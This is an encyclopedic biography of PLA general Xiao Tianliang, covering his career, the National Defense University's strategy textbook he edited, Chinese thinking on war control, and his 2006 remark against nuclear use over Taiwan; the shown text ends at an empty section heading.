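# Xiao Tianliang: Chinese general, strategy scholar and textbook editor

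## His career from enlistment to full general

Xiao Tianliang (肖天亮, born November 1962) is a Chinese general and scholar of military strategy. He spent most of his career at the National Defense University in Beijing, the senior school of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and became its president in 2023. Foreign analysts know him mainly as chief editor of *Science of Military Strategy*, the university's textbook on the subject, which they study for clues to how Chinese officers think about war. Some also quote his own work. Fiona Cunningham's 2025 book *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, for example, uses a lecture he gave in 2006.

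Xiao was the university's vice president from December 2014 until February 2023, and the editions of the textbook that made his name abroad came out in those years. Foreign writing often introduces him by that title, which is now out of date.

The public record of Xiao's life is thin for a man who reached the top rank of the Chinese military. Most of it comes from two short biographies. The first, an online encyclopedia article titled *Xiao Tianliang*, takes its dates from Chinese press reports, chiefly one by Yue Huairang in the Shanghai news outlet The Paper on 3 September 2016. The second, UPNM's *CV of Xiao Tianliang*, is a single paragraph in English that Malaysia's National Defence University posted in July 2023. It has almost no dates, but it reads like a translation of an official Chinese biography. The two are consistent on most points but disagree about what he did during his one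 known period away from teaching.

### Rank and grade

The PLA has three ranks of general officer: major general (少将), lieutenant general (中将) and general (上将). Major general comes directly above senior colonel, since the Chinese system has no brigadier general, and general is the highest rank an officer on active service can hold. The navy uses the same Chinese words, which English writers often translate as rear admiral, vice admiral and admiral. This can confuse a reader looking for Xiao, because the encyclopedia article puts him in the navy while the English-language Chinese press calls him a general, which is the same rank as admiral.

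A PLA officer's standing depends on both his rank and the grade of his post. Grades run from platoon leader up to the Central Military Commission, the body chaired by Xi Jinping that commands the armed forces. Grade determines who is senior to whom, which posts an officer can take next and when he has to retire. For decades it counted for more than rank, though rules that took effect in 2021 are meant to shift some of that weight to rank. A given grade usually allows more than one rank, so an officer may take up a bigger job first and receive the matching rank a year or more later.

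Xiao twice took a post before reaching the rank that matched it. He became vice president as a major general and was promoted to lieutenant general twenty months later. He was a lieutenant general when he became president, a post with the same grade as commander of one of China's five regional theaters, and UPNM still listed him at that rank five months later. Working out his seniority on a given date therefore requires both his post and his rank.

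### The National Defense University

The university that employed him dates in its present form from 1985, when Deng Xiaoping ordered its creation, but it traces its origins to a school from 1927. It is headquartered in Haidian, in north-west Beijing, and answers to the Central Military Commission. As elsewhere in the PLA, its president shares authority with a political commissar, who is responsible for the Party's control of the institution.

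Most of the university's students are well into their careers. Officers study strategy, joint operations and the command of campaigns (in Chinese usage, the level of war between strategy and the single battle), often before taking a senior post. The university also trains civilian officials and foreign officers, and its staff do research and write textbooks for the rest of the military.

The alumni careers listed in China Vitae, a database of biographies of Chinese officials, give an idea of who attends the university. Chang Wanquan, later minister of defence and a member of the Central Military Commission, studied there in 1994 and 1995, and from 1998 to 2000 he directed its department for the study of campaigns. Fu Tinggui, who later joined the Party's Central Committee and held a post in the national legislature, studied there in the late 1980s and again in 2001. The database also lists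 Chen Chuankuo as graduating in 1970, fifteen years before the university existed under its present name. Presumably he attended one of the schools it absorbed. The error is harmless, but it shows how loosely compilers put these lists together, and Xiao's own biographies deserve the same caution.

The university also helps steer the PLA's other schools. On 27 November 2019 it opened a twelve-day course for 156 heads and teaching directors of military academies from across the PLA and bureau chiefs from the Central Military Commission and the services. PLA Daily (2021), the military's own newspaper, presented the course as an effort to agree on the direction of military education after a reorganisation of the academies. It also described a review session where academy heads had to defend their plans against blunt questions, including one about the bottleneck in training people for joint operations.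 Xiao was a vice president of the university at the time.

Xinhua and China Vitae call the school the "University of National Defense", while China Daily calls it the "PLA National Defense University". The National University of Defense Technology is a different school, devoted to science and engineering. PLA Daily credits it with building the military's first platform for open online courses, in 2013. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, is also separate. It publishes its own *Science of Military Strategy*, so readers can easily credit Xiao with a book he had no part in editing.

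### From Zaoyang to the presidency

Xiao comes from Zaoyang, a city in Hubei province, central China. He enlisted in 1979, at sixteen or seventeen. Neither biography lists a unit, posting or first degree for him before 2000, when he earned a doctorate at the National Defense University and stayed on to teach. He was thirty-seven and almost halfway through his military career.

His doctorate was in military science. At some point he became a professor and a supervisor of doctoral students. UPNM also calls him "academic leader of military strategy", which looks like a translation of the Chinese title for the professor who heads a university discipline. By 2006 he was established enough to lecture at the Academy of Military Sciences, his university's rival in the field.

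In 2007 he left teaching for the South Sea Fleet, the part of the Chinese navy responsible for the South China Sea, and he became a major general there in July 2008. He returned to the university's strategy department in 2011 and became a vice president of the university in December 2014, aged fifty-two. That month its president, Song Puxuan, left to command the Beijing Military Region. Xiao served under three more presidents before becoming president himself in February 2023.

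| Rank | Date | Age | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major general | July 2008 | 45 | Staff post in the South Sea Fleet |
| Lieutenant general | August 2016 | 53 | Vice president of the university |
| General | 28 March 2024 | 61 | President of the university |

The dates of the first two promotions, the fleet posting and the return to the university come second-hand from Yue's 2016 report, through the encyclopedia article, though The Paper published that report within weeks of the promotion to lieutenant general. The date of the presidency is better supported. Lin Yunshi reported it in the business magazine Caixin on 23 February 2023, under a headline with the verb 转正, which Chinese speakers use when a deputy or a probationer gets the full job. That is the date the news came out, and Xiao may have taken over somewhat earlier, since the PLA often reveals new appointments in passing.

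His last promotion, to full general, is the best documented event of his life. Xinhua's *Xi presents order to promote military officers to rank of general* (2024) covered it the same day. At a ceremony in Beijing, Xi presented certificates to Xiao and to Wang Renhua, who headed the military's political and legal affairs commission. Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, read out the order, which Xi had signed, and He Weidong, the other vice chairman, presided. Xinhua identified Xiao as president of the university, and China Daily's *Xi promotes PLA officers to highest military rank* (2024) gave both men the same posts. These two reports should be enough to correct any source that still calls Xiao vice president.

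### What he did in the fleet

According to *Xiao Tianliang*, Xiao went to the South Sea Fleet in 2007 as deputy director of its political department. UPNM describes him as "acting deputy chief of staff" of the same fleet, which it calls the "South China Sea Fleet", another translation of the name. A fleet's political department handles Party organisation, personnel files, propaganda and discipline, while its chief of staff and his deputies handle plans, training and operations. The staff post would have been much more relevant experience for a professor of strategy, and it would make him a more credible writer on naval war.

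The PLA regularly sends academy teachers to spend time in real posts in operational units while keeping their place at the academy. The Chinese term for this is 代职, and a translator without a good English equivalent could easily have chosen "acting". If so, Xiao may have been on attachment to the fleet and never a naval staff officer in the ordinary sense. Nothing else in the record confirms this, and the dates don't fit it well. Such attachments tend to be short, while the encyclopedia article leaves about four years between his departure for the fleet and his next post at the university.

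The simplest explanation for the two accounts is that he held both jobs, working temporarily on the staff side and also serving in the political department, and that each biography mentions only one. Four years is long enough for both, but this is a guess. His promotion in July 2008 does not settle the question, because both posts are deputy positions in a fleet department and a new major general could plausibly have filled either.

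The CV is closer to Xiao himself, since his own university presumably supplied it. A university is unlikely to get its president's old job wrong, though it might well choose the more military of two old jobs for a foreign audience. The Paper's account is older and gives more exact dates, and a Chinese reporter had no translation problem. On balance, it is safe to say that Xiao held a deputy-level post in the South Sea Fleet from 2007, possibly on attachment, and that the sources disagree about what kind of post it was.

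The biographies also disagree about his post in the university's strategy department. The encyclopedia article has him returning in 2011 as deputy director, whereas UPNM lists him as director. He probably came back as deputy and was later promoted, since three years passed before he became vice president, and a one-paragraph CV would naturally give only the higher post. Neither biography gives a date for such a promotion.

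### A scholar in a commander's post

Xiao's predecessor, Xu Xueqiang, was a more typical president in that he spent only a short part of his career at the university. He came from air force command, took over in August 2021 and was a full general by September. He then left to head the Central Military Commission's department for weapons development.

Many earlier presidents fit that pattern. Xing Shizhong, who held the post from 1995 to 2002, had been deputy commander of the Lanzhou Military Region. Ma Xiaotian was a pilot who later commanded the air force. Wang Xibin had led the 27th Group Army, a formation of several divisions or brigades. Song Puxuan is the clearest example. Guo's *宋普选出任军委后勤保障部部长*, a Global Times report on Song's appointment as the military's logistics chief, traces his career from an operations section through a division and the 54th Group Army to deputy command of the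 Nanjing Military Region. He then led the university, followed by the Beijing Military Region and the Northern Theater.

Xiao had never commanded anything comparable, as far as anyone has reported. Even if the more military account of his fleet years is right, he was one of several deputies on a staff. His qualifications were a doctorate, a long teaching record, the textbook and eight years as vice president. He had also lectured twice to the Politburo, the Party's leading body, which few professors do.

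Xiao's appointment alone seems too little evidence that Xi's military had begun to value thinkers over commanders. He was not the first academic to run one of the PLA's leading institutions, since Yang Xuejun, a computer scientist, had become president of the Academy of Military Sciences in 2017. Xiao may simply have been the practical choice, because Xu left after a short term and Xiao, as a deputy at the university, knew it thoroughly and could take over at once. Xinhua's report of the 2024 ceremony gives no reasons for either man's promotion, and Chinese military announcements rarely do.

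The appointment shows only that by 2023 the lack of a major command no longer barred an officer from a post on the same grade as a theater commander's or, a year later, from the rank that goes with it. Xu received the rank within weeks of taking over, while Xiao waited thirteen months. The delay may have been due to Xiao's background, or simply to the timing of promotions, which the Central Military Commission hands out a few at a time.

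## The strategy textbook he edited

The Chinese title of Xiao's textbook is 战略学. The usual English version, *Science of Military Strategy*, makes it sound grander than it is. The last character, 学, means much the same as "-ology" in "sociology", and a plainer translation would be "Strategic Studies" or just "Strategy". UPNM's list of his publications includes "Strategy" and, a few lines later, "Strategy Science", which are surely the same book.

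The textbook is intended for the university's students, who are commanders of senior colonel rank and above. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, compared the 2017 and 2020 texts in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021), a good short guide in English to their contents.

### Contents

The 2020 text has 452 pages, with an introduction and 25 chapters in three parts. Part one follows a strategist's work in order, from judging the situation to deciding, planning, carrying out the plan and evaluating the result. Part two covers particular problems, such as crises, deterrence, "new domains", the planning and control of a war, operations other than war and the use of forces abroad. Part three has a chapter on how each force should develop, from the army and navy to the space and cyber forces, the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary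 force that includes the coast guard) and the reserves.

Most of part one is abstract and hardly mentions the PLA, so it is hard to learn secrets from it. In 2020, for example, the drafters added advice that planners setting a national military strategy should balance resources between the main theater and the others. They presented this as advice any state could follow, though a foreign reader will think of Taiwan.

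The 2020 revision is only ten pages and one chapter longer than the 2017 one, and much of the new material just brings the text up to date. The PLA set up a Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016, too late for the 2017 text, so the chapter on it first appears in 2020. The drafters also rewrote the chapter on the People's Armed Police, which had taken over the coast guard in 2018. In it they call for a coast guard able to protect China's rights in the "far seas", which may hint at a role well beyond its present waters.

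The chapter on war operations also grew from eight types to ten. The drafters put strategic reconnaissance and early warning first, and they added "maritime maneuver operations", in which several services together seize control of important seas and sea passages. They name no places but note that such fighting would happen far from home and be hard to supply. The chapter on war planning has a new section on wartime political work, which covers keeping the troops loyal, controlling news and weakening the enemy's will, partly through social media such as WeChat and Weibo. Wuthnow remarks that other parts of the chapter could apply to any military, but this section opens with the Communist Party's work in the PLA's operations.

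### Two institutions, one title

The Academy of Military Sciences' separate book has the same title in Chinese as well. The dates below come from China Brief, and the older editors' names are the ones scholars usually cite.

| Year | Institution | Chief editor |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Academy of Military Sciences | Gao Rui |
| 1999 | National Defense University | Wang Wenrong |
| 2001 | Academy of Military Sciences | Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi |
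| 2013 | Academy of Military Sciences | Shou Xiaosong |
| 2015 | National Defense University | Xiao Tianliang |
| May 2017 (revision) | National Defense University | Xiao Tianliang |
| August 2020 (revision) | National Defense University | Xiao Tianliang |

Xiao therefore edited one new edition and two revisions of it. Foreign writers often call all three "editions", which is mostly harmless. Treating all the books in the table as one series is more misleading, but it is an easy mistake to make. CNA, an American research organisation, published a chapter comparing the "1987 and 1999 editions", although the Academy produced one of those books and the university the other. Some sources also wrongly list the 2020 text as the Academy's fourth edition.

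Readers who have the Chinese book in hand can tell the two institutions' versions apart by the publication page. The Academy's 2013 book credits the Academy's department of military strategy research and gives the Academy's press as publisher and December 2013 as the date. Xiao's versions come from the university's press. The contents are less help because the two institutions' books cover many of the same topics. The Pritzker Military Museum & Library's record for *The science of military strategy* (2005), the English translation of the Academy's 2001 book, lists chapters on strategic decision, war control and strategic deterrence, all of which have counterparts in Xiao's versions.

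The Academy's 2001 and 2013 books dominated foreign study of the subject before Xiao's became widely available. Fravel (2016) compared the two in *China's Changing Approach to Military Strategy* and found gradual rather than radical change. The Academy's writers kept traditional ideas such as "active defense" and adapted them to new conditions. They also argued that China's growing overseas interests, new technology and the posture of possible enemies were enlarging the area in which the PLA would have to fight. The university's 2020 passage on distant maritime operations fits that argument well, and Wuthnow likewise concluded that the 2020 text was not a fundamental rethinking. The two institutions therefore seem to agree on the broad direction, but a quotation from the Academy's book is not evidence of what Xiao taught.

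### Translations

The Academy had its own experts translate the 2001 book, and its press in Beijing published the translation in 2005. In a review also titled *The Science of Military Strategy*, Erickson called it the PLA's first English-language volume on strategy. He thought readers should ask what message the Academy meant to send foreigners, since it had deliberately made the book available to them. Copies were hard to find by 2015, according to Taiwan in Perspective's blog post *People's Liberation Army textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015).

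The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research institute on China, published a full English translation of the 2020 text of Xiao's book in January 2022, in its series *In Their Own Words*. No Chinese institution chose the text or the wording for foreigners, so Erickson's worry applies to it much less. However, the institute used an automated translation engine. The result is good enough for finding out what a chapter is about, but any argument that depends on one word needs to be checked against the Chinese original.

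Wuthnow translates the title of chapter 12, 战局控制, as "War Control". Xiao's research specialism, 战争控制, is also called "war control" in English, so someone reading only English would take the two terms for one. The chapter title refers more narrowly to controlling the course of a war already under way.

*Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8*, a separate translation of the chapter on deterrence by CSIS, a Washington research institute, has 战赂威慑 in its heading where the book must have 战略威慑, "strategic deterrence". The copying error replaces 略 with 赂, which means "bribe".

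### What Xiao can take credit for

The chief editor (主编) of a Chinese textbook heads the team that produces it. He normally plans the book, chooses or approves the contributors and is responsible for the final text, but he need not write much of it. Foreign writers first cite "Xiao Tianliang, ed.", but after a few citations they tend to drop the "ed." and attribute the book's statements to Xiao himself.

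One to three specialists wrote each chapter of the book, and a team led by Xiao then coordinated the whole. Wuthnow calls this group the "drafting team" (通稿组), though the Chinese term suggests people who make a complete manuscript consistent more than people who write the first version. The other members he names are Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the university's National Security College, and Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao, two professors from its office for research on military strategy. Wuthnow thinks the team did this well, since the result reads as one coherent work.

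Wuthnow does not say who wrote which chapter. Xiao presumably approved each passage, or at least let it through under his name, and he probably had strong views on what belonged in the book. But a sentence about aircraft carriers in the navy chapter is evidence of what a naval specialist wrote and what Xiao found acceptable for senior officers to read, not of Xiao's own opinion of carriers.

### The prizes

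UPNM says the book won two first prizes, one for teaching achievements in the PLA and one in the first National Teaching Material Construction Award. It gives no dates and does not say which version won. The CV also lists four awards for Xiao himself: a gold award for training military talent, a military prize for progress in science and technology, a national teaching award and a PLA book award. The book award may have been for the textbook or for one of his other works.

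The national award covers civilian as well as military education. The National Textbook Committee opened the first competition with a notice in 2020, which allowed for up to 1,000 winning textbooks, from school readers upward. Higher education, presumably the category for a military university's textbook, had up to 400 prizes: four special, 80 first and the rest second. A first prize in that category would have put Xiao's book among the top 84 at most. The committee also sent its notice to the Central Military Commission's training department, so entries from the PLA were not unusual.

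The award is a real honor for a textbook, but the judges were in no position to approve a military strategy. The committee announced the award as a way to carry out Xi's instructions on teaching materials and to display China's achievements in the field, especially since the 2012 Party congress. A book that did well on those terms was presumably sound teaching material and politically acceptable.

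### Intelligentized war, from one revision to the next

Chinese military writers divide modern war into stages by its leading technology. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, and "informationized" war depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons. The next stage is "intelligentized" war (智能化战争), in which artificial intelligence shapes weapons, command and operations. Wuthnow notes that the idea usually also covers other technologies, such as robotics, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and the analysis of very large data sets.

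PLA analysts had written about this for years before textbook authors took it up. The 2017 text contained some references to it, but the navy chapter still discussed equipment modernisation in terms of mechanised and informationised systems.

In October 2017, five months after that revision came out, Xi told the Party congress that the PLA should speed up its "intelligentization". In July 2019, the government's defence white paper described intelligentized war as on the horizon.

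By August 2020 the word "intelligentized" was in most of the chapters on the individual services. The navy's specialists had rewritten their section on equipment to call for progress on a range of "intelligentized equipment". The new logistics chapter listed unmanned and intelligentized support among the capabilities the force needed. According to the section on political work, hostile propaganda and attempts to induce defections were growing more intense in informationized and intelligentized wars, which gave the Party another reason to control what its soldiers read.

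The textbook's sections differ on how big a change this is. In the postscript, the drafters justify the revision partly by a "major trend" in the form of war, from informationized to intelligentized. In chapter 10, the specialists on war planning are more cautious, treating AI as a growing feature of the familiar kind of war that has not yet produced a new kind. They still call the wars that China must prepare for "informationized local wars", and they add that the intelligentized features of such wars are becoming steadily more apparent.

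This caution may reflect a considered view of the technology, or it may only reflect official policy. "Winning informationized local wars" was the formula in the strategy that the Central Military Commission adopted in 2014, and a textbook team could hardly drop it on its own authority. The team could and did add AI to the formula, but the postscript doesn't prove that the PLA had already switched to planning for AI-driven war.

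None of the additions that Wuthnow describes deals with human control of weapons or the risks of handing military decisions to machines. They concern what the services should acquire and how war is changing. A warning would fit most naturally in the chapters on crises, deterrence and war control, which deal with keeping a war from starting or getting out of hand, but he reports no changes to them. He was picking out highlights from a long book, though, so this is weak evidence that the book leaves the problem out. The text is also old by the standards of the technology, having come out more than two years before ChatGPT.

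### Biology as a field of military struggle

A much shorter passage has most alarmed foreign readers. The 2017 revision added a section on biology to the chapter in part two on "military struggle in new domains". Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick drew attention to this section in the American magazine Defense One in August 2019, especially its mention of "specific ethnic genetic attacks", meaning attacks with biological weapons that would harm people of one ancestry more than others.

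The section mentions such attacks as something that future biological warfare might include. That falls short of a plan to carry them out, and armies routinely teach officers about weapons they expect others to use. China has been a party to the treaty banning biological weapons since 1984. Still, the editors deliberately listed biology beside space and cyberspace as a field of military struggle, which shows that they thought future commanders should regard it as more than a medical matter, though it is not evidence of a weapons programme.

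### Doctrine or teaching material

Analysts disagree about how much authority the book has. The China Aerospace Studies Institute calls the 2020 text a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. In the American forces, a capstone publication ranks highest in an official hierarchy, and officers must normally follow it. CSIS more cautiously calls the book an authoritative study reference. Wuthnow calls it "doctrinal teaching materials" but denies that it is doctrine in itself.

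There is a respectable case for the higher estimate. The PLA's senior school produced the book to teach its future commanders, and Wuthnow himself thinks it likely that the authors drew on classified material. The obvious candidate is the military strategic guidelines, China's actual military strategy, which the Central Military Commission sets and has not published in recent years. One of the judgements behind the guidelines is the "basic operational form", the main way the PLA expects to fight. In the 2020 text, the drafters announced that this had changed from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", in which the services coordinate closely across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and what Chinese writers call the cognitive domain, meaning people's perceptions and thinking. A professor would be unlikely to make up such a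 change. If it came from the guidelines, the textbook shows outsiders part of a document they cannot otherwise see.

Joe McReynolds, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, offered another reason, which Taiwan in Perspective quotes. He argued that a comprehensive study can't leave out a subject as central as network warfare, and that the way the book is written ensures that readers get something close to an authoritative consensus within the PLA. He was writing about the Academy's book, though, and 35 scholars worked on its 2013 edition. His argument applies only partly to the university's book, because a few specialists wrote each chapter and a small team at one school smoothed the whole text. A consensus text also tends to omit arguments that officers are still having, so outside readers may miss them.

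Wuthnow's description seems the better one, mainly because the Commission decided first and the textbook followed, perhaps years later. The drafters wrote in the postscript that the new strategic guidelines were a key reason for the 2020 revision. Similarly, the logistics force had existed for almost four years before it got a chapter. The Commission also tells the PLA directly how to fight. In November 2020, three months after the revision came out, it issued an outline for joint operations, and an officer who found a conflict between that outline and his old textbook would presumably follow the outline.

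A change between revisions of the textbook is good evidence that the people in charge of educating senior officers wanted them to learn something new, and the change in the "basic operational form" is probably evidence of more than that. But a passage carried over unchanged may reflect current policy, or it may be there because nobody got round to revising it. A passage about what a state might do is very poor evidence of what China intends to do.

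The university's book may also become more important, since PLA contacts have suggested to foreign researchers that the university would now handle strategy and the Academy would handle the lower levels of war. This arrangement is unconfirmed and a little odd, because the university also publishes the standard textbook on campaigns, last revised in 2006. If the work is divided this way, the Academy may not publish another *Science of Military Strategy*.

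## His own writing and statements on strategy

Besides the textbook, UPNM's CV for Xiao lists three books by him: *Military Diplomacy of New China*, *Research on War Control* and *Non-war Application of Military Forces*. It gives only their titles and does not describe his arguments.

In these titles, "non-war application" is the Chinese counterpart of the American term "operations other than war", which covers work such as disaster relief, peacekeeping and evacuating citizens from a foreign crisis. "New China" means the People's Republic, founded in 1949, and its military diplomacy consists of the PLA's dealings with foreign forces, from visits to joint exercises. War control is the study of how to limit a war. All three subjects suited official policy from 2004, when Hu Jintao, then China's leader, gave the PLA "new historic missions" that included responding to crises and containing war.

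None of the books listed in Xiao's CV has a title about artificial intelligence or intelligentized war. This is weak evidence that he lacks interest in the subject, because a one-paragraph CV that names only books could easily omit an article or an interview. The textbook has passages on intelligentized war, but a team wrote it, so they can't replace a statement signed by Xiao.

### What war control means

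Two American studies explain well how Chinese officers write about war control. *Managing Conflict* (Kaufman and Hartnett 2016), written for CNA, examines about two dozen Chinese texts. *War Control* (Laird 2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers much of the same subject matter. Neither study is about Xiao. Kaufman and Hartnett do not list his book among their references, and Laird's closest link to him is the university's 2015 textbook, which he cites through another scholar's article. The studies describe the field Xiao worked in, and he may have disagreed with his colleagues on any particular point.

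The field was new when Xiao entered it. An analyst whom Kaufman and Hartnett quote dated the start of the PLA's methodical study of the subject to 1999, a year before Xiao finished his doctorate. In 2005, scholars at the Academy of Military Sciences were still advising their colleagues to take what was reasonable from Western work and build a Chinese theory on it. In 2014, Lieutenant General Liu Shenyang traced the concept to control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems.

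The PLA's military encyclopedia has the definition of war control closest to Xiao's own institution, since the National Defense University's research department edited its 2007 volume on strategy. That volume defines war control as the "monitoring and limiting actions" that those who guide strategy apply to a war's outbreak, development, scale, intensity and consequences.

In the Chinese sense, a government controls a war when events move no faster, and become no more violent, than it can manage to its own advantage. Kaufman and Hartnett point out that this is different from de-escalation, though it often involves calming things down.

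### From crisis to settlement

Chinese writers place conflicts on a scale that runs from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war. Before a war, the aim is to stop a dispute from moving up the scale. Planners should prepare responses in advance, find out quickly what the opponent intends and try non-military means first. If those fail, they should not hesitate to deter the opponent with military force. Zhao Ziyu and Zhao Jingfang, analysts at Xiao's university, add that officials should talk to the other side through several official and private channels while concealing part of what they intend.

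The hardest stage to manage is what some of these writers call "quasi-war", in which forces confront each other and may even fight, but neither side considers itself at war. The PLA would then aim both to keep the crisis from becoming a war and to prepare to win one. The same troop movement could serve either aim, so an opponent would have trouble telling which was meant.

Once a war has begun, commanders are supposed to limit its goals, targets, methods, area and length. In the fullest instructions Laird quotes, the Academy's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says commanders should try to make the enemy come to terms without threatening its survival or stripping it of all its forces, and should keep the fighting within a certain zone. It also warns against a "blind expansion" of political goals when operations are going well, and against recklessness when the original goals are out of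 reach.

Much of the confidence that commanders can do all this comes from technology. Three PLA officers argued in 2010 that better reconnaissance lets commanders see more of the battlefield and that networked command lets them react faster. In their view, precision and non-lethal weapons then let a commander control the scale and intensity of the fighting.

Chinese writers prefer to end a war quickly and on good terms, but they accept compromise if China cannot win. They say leaders should weigh the interests at stake, the losses from fighting on and the chance of success. Some allow concessions on lesser interests but not on "core" ones. Kaufman and Hartnett complain, reasonably, that nobody explains how to weigh these factors against each other, so a foreign government could not use them to predict when Beijing would settle. Wang Xixin, another lieutenant general, extends war control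 to keeping order after the settlement.

Laird was struck that these writers usually give protecting China's economic development as the reason for limiting war. They seldom mention the danger of nuclear catastrophe, the main worry of Western writers on the subject. He also suspects an unstated political motive, since an economic collapse could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

### Seizing the initiative

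The principle of seizing the initiative is hard to reconcile with this restraint. Chinese officers learn to strike early and hard, before the enemy is ready, and then keep the enemy reacting. The three officers who praised technology also described two good moments to attack: while the enemy is still assembling its forces, and when there are clear signs of an invasion, at which point the PLA might send troops across the border first.

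A commander who follows this advice may start the war he is supposed to prevent. To be ready to strike first, he has to move forces, raise alert levels and perhaps disrupt the enemy's communications, and the enemy will see these steps as signs of an imminent attack. If its missiles and aircraft are vulnerable, it has a reason to use them before it loses them. Laird contrasts this with the view of Alexander George, an American scholar of crises, who concluded from the Cold War that leaders in a crisis should slow military movements to leave pauses for diplomacy.

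The problem is worse in quasi-war, a stage at which some Chinese writers recommend limited strikes to test the opponent's intentions or persuade it to back down. Kaufman and Hartnett worry most that an opponent who knows how much the PLA values the initiative would mistake such a strike for the start of a full attack.

The 2015 textbook lists eight ways of signalling resolve to an adversary, from public statements to limited attacks as a warning. The list includes attacks on the adversary's information systems, which Laird notes were absent from similar Chinese lists of the early 2000s. The signals are meant to convince the adversary that China will escalate fully unless the adversary gives in. Laird objects that an adversary convinced of this might see no point in holding back. Xiao was the textbook's chief editor, so he at least considered the list fit to teach, though his own book on war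 control may take a different view.

Kaufman and Hartnett found that some PLA writers temper the emphasis on seizing the initiative by also urging commanders to preserve stability, stay flexible and be able to absorb a first blow. They concluded that the wish for the initiative would not by itself decide how the PLA behaved in a crisis. Laird concedes that American doctrine has the same tension, since "seize the initiative" is a standard phase in US operational planning.

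### Whether a war can be controlled

Laird's broader criticism is that Chinese writers treat war as an engineering problem, assuming that a well-informed commander with good equipment can control its intensity. But an enemy makes its own choices and misreads signals, and even one's own forces are hard to control. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders struggled to keep track of the standing orders their own ships and aircraft were operating under. More complex technology can also add new kinds of accident. A leader who believes he is in full control will be slow to notice that his own actions are driving the escalation.

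Laird also says that Chinese strategists never discuss accidental or inadvertent escalation, which results from a mistake or from a step that the other side takes more seriously than intended. This seems too strong. Kaufman and Hartnett found growing awareness of both in parts of the PLA, and they include a table from a National Defense University teaching text that lists responses liable to make a crisis escalate. But they found no writer who applied the idea to the PLA's own principles, such as striking early. Laird does not read Chinese and worked from translations, so Kaufman and Hartnett's version of the criticism is probably more reliable.

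Laird acknowledges several counterarguments. Officers may discuss risks in private but keep quiet about them in public, because open discussion would show an enemy where China feels vulnerable. In space and cyber warfare, the silence may also be meant to keep Americans nervous. Faith in technology is not unique to China either, since American enthusiasts for networked warfare have made much the same promises. Laird ends by conceding that Chinese thinking may not be underdeveloped, and that Americans may simply be unwilling to hear it.

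The charge of overconfidence has held up better than the charge of silence. *Planning for Escalation*, a later study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, covers two decades of civilian and military writing and finds a shared belief that escalation can be controlled with the right tools and conditions. It adds that PLA planners seem to dislike uncertainty more than risk. If so, they might prefer a dangerous plan they think they can predict to a safer one that leaves more to chance.

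### The 2006 remark on nuclear weapons and Taiwan

In a 2006 lecture at the Academy of Military Sciences, Xiao addressed one question of war control. He said that if China were forced into a war to prevent Taiwan's independence, it could not use nuclear weapons or attack Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Otherwise, he asked, "how can we face international society and explain to our grandchildren"? The encyclopedia article *Xiao Tianliang* takes this English quotation from page 106 of Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*.

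His reasons are China's standing in the world and the judgement of later generations. He does not mention American retaliation or the risk of the war getting out of hand, which is surprising in a specialist on war control, but the quotation has a gap and he may have discussed those risks elsewhere in the lecture. His second prohibition goes beyond China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Dropping a conventional bomb on a reactor would not break that promise, but it could spread radiation among people Beijing regards as its citizens.

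The quotation from Xiao indicates that he thought China must not use nuclear weapons over Taiwan. The encyclopedia article goes further, reporting that he said China "would not consider" it. The opinion was probably honest, since he was addressing fellow military scholars and had no foreigners to reassure. But he was a professor and not yet a general, and nothing known of his career gave him a say in nuclear policy. He was also speaking twenty years ago, when China's arsenal was much smaller.

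Other Chinese officers and scholars were less categorical. Laird cites a secret 2004 textbook by China's missile force that has since reached Western readers. It lists four situations in which the PLA would ask the leadership to lower the threshold for nuclear use, including threatened conventional strikes on China's nuclear facilities or major cities. A war over Taiwan that drew in the United States might well create one of these situations. The journal article *The Taiwan strait and the future of China's no-first-use nuclear policy* reports increasing Chinese discussion of using nuclear deterrence to keep American forces out. It concludes that China is unlikely to formally renounce its no-first-use policy but might still threaten first use in a real crisis.

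According to CISAC's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a notice for a talk she gave at Stanford University, Cunningham asks how a state can use force for political ends without setting off a nuclear war. She argues that China came to rely on cyber attacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles to coerce its adversaries, while other nuclear powers preferred nuclear threats or the means to win a decisive conventional victory. Xiao's remark would fit this argument, because an officer who thought nuclear weapons unusable over Taiwan would have had good reason to want such alternatives.

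Strategists who believe that China must not use nuclear weapons can come to believe that nobody will. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel found Chinese strategists confident that a war with the United States would not go nuclear. They warn that this confidence may keep the strategists from noticing how such a war could escalate. American experts worry more about a war escalating to nuclear use by accident, but are more confident that nuclear use could stay limited once it began. Cunningham and Fravel think that this combination could push a war rapidly towards unlimited nuclear exchange. Xiao's remark does not go as far as the Chinese strategists' view, because he spoke only of what China should do and made no prediction about the Americans.

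### Lectures to the Politburo and abroad

The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert usually briefs the Party's leaders on a chosen subject. UPNM's CV connects Xiao with the sessions of August 2014 and July 2021, but the sentence lost its verb in translation, so his role is unclear. The evidence is better for the first session, because the headline of Yue's 2016 report in The Paper says that he had lectured to the Politburo. He probably lectured at the second too, since he was not a Politburo member and had little other reason to attend, and a CV would hardly mention the session if he had only listened. Neither the CV nor the headline gives a subject.

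The first session came four months before he became vice president of the university. It may have helped him get the job, or his good reputation may have earned him both. Being asked to brief the leadership shows that officials trusted him to explain military questions to it, but doesn't establish that his advice shaped policy.

The CV also lists lectures in Japan, Zambia, Tunisia and other countries, and an invitation to visit Georgetown University in Washington, though it is unclear whether he lectured there. The CV doesn't date any of these trips or show whether Xiao made them as a professor, speaking more or less for himself, or as a general conducting military diplomacy, a subject on which he wrote a book.

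## Reports of his removal and what the record shows

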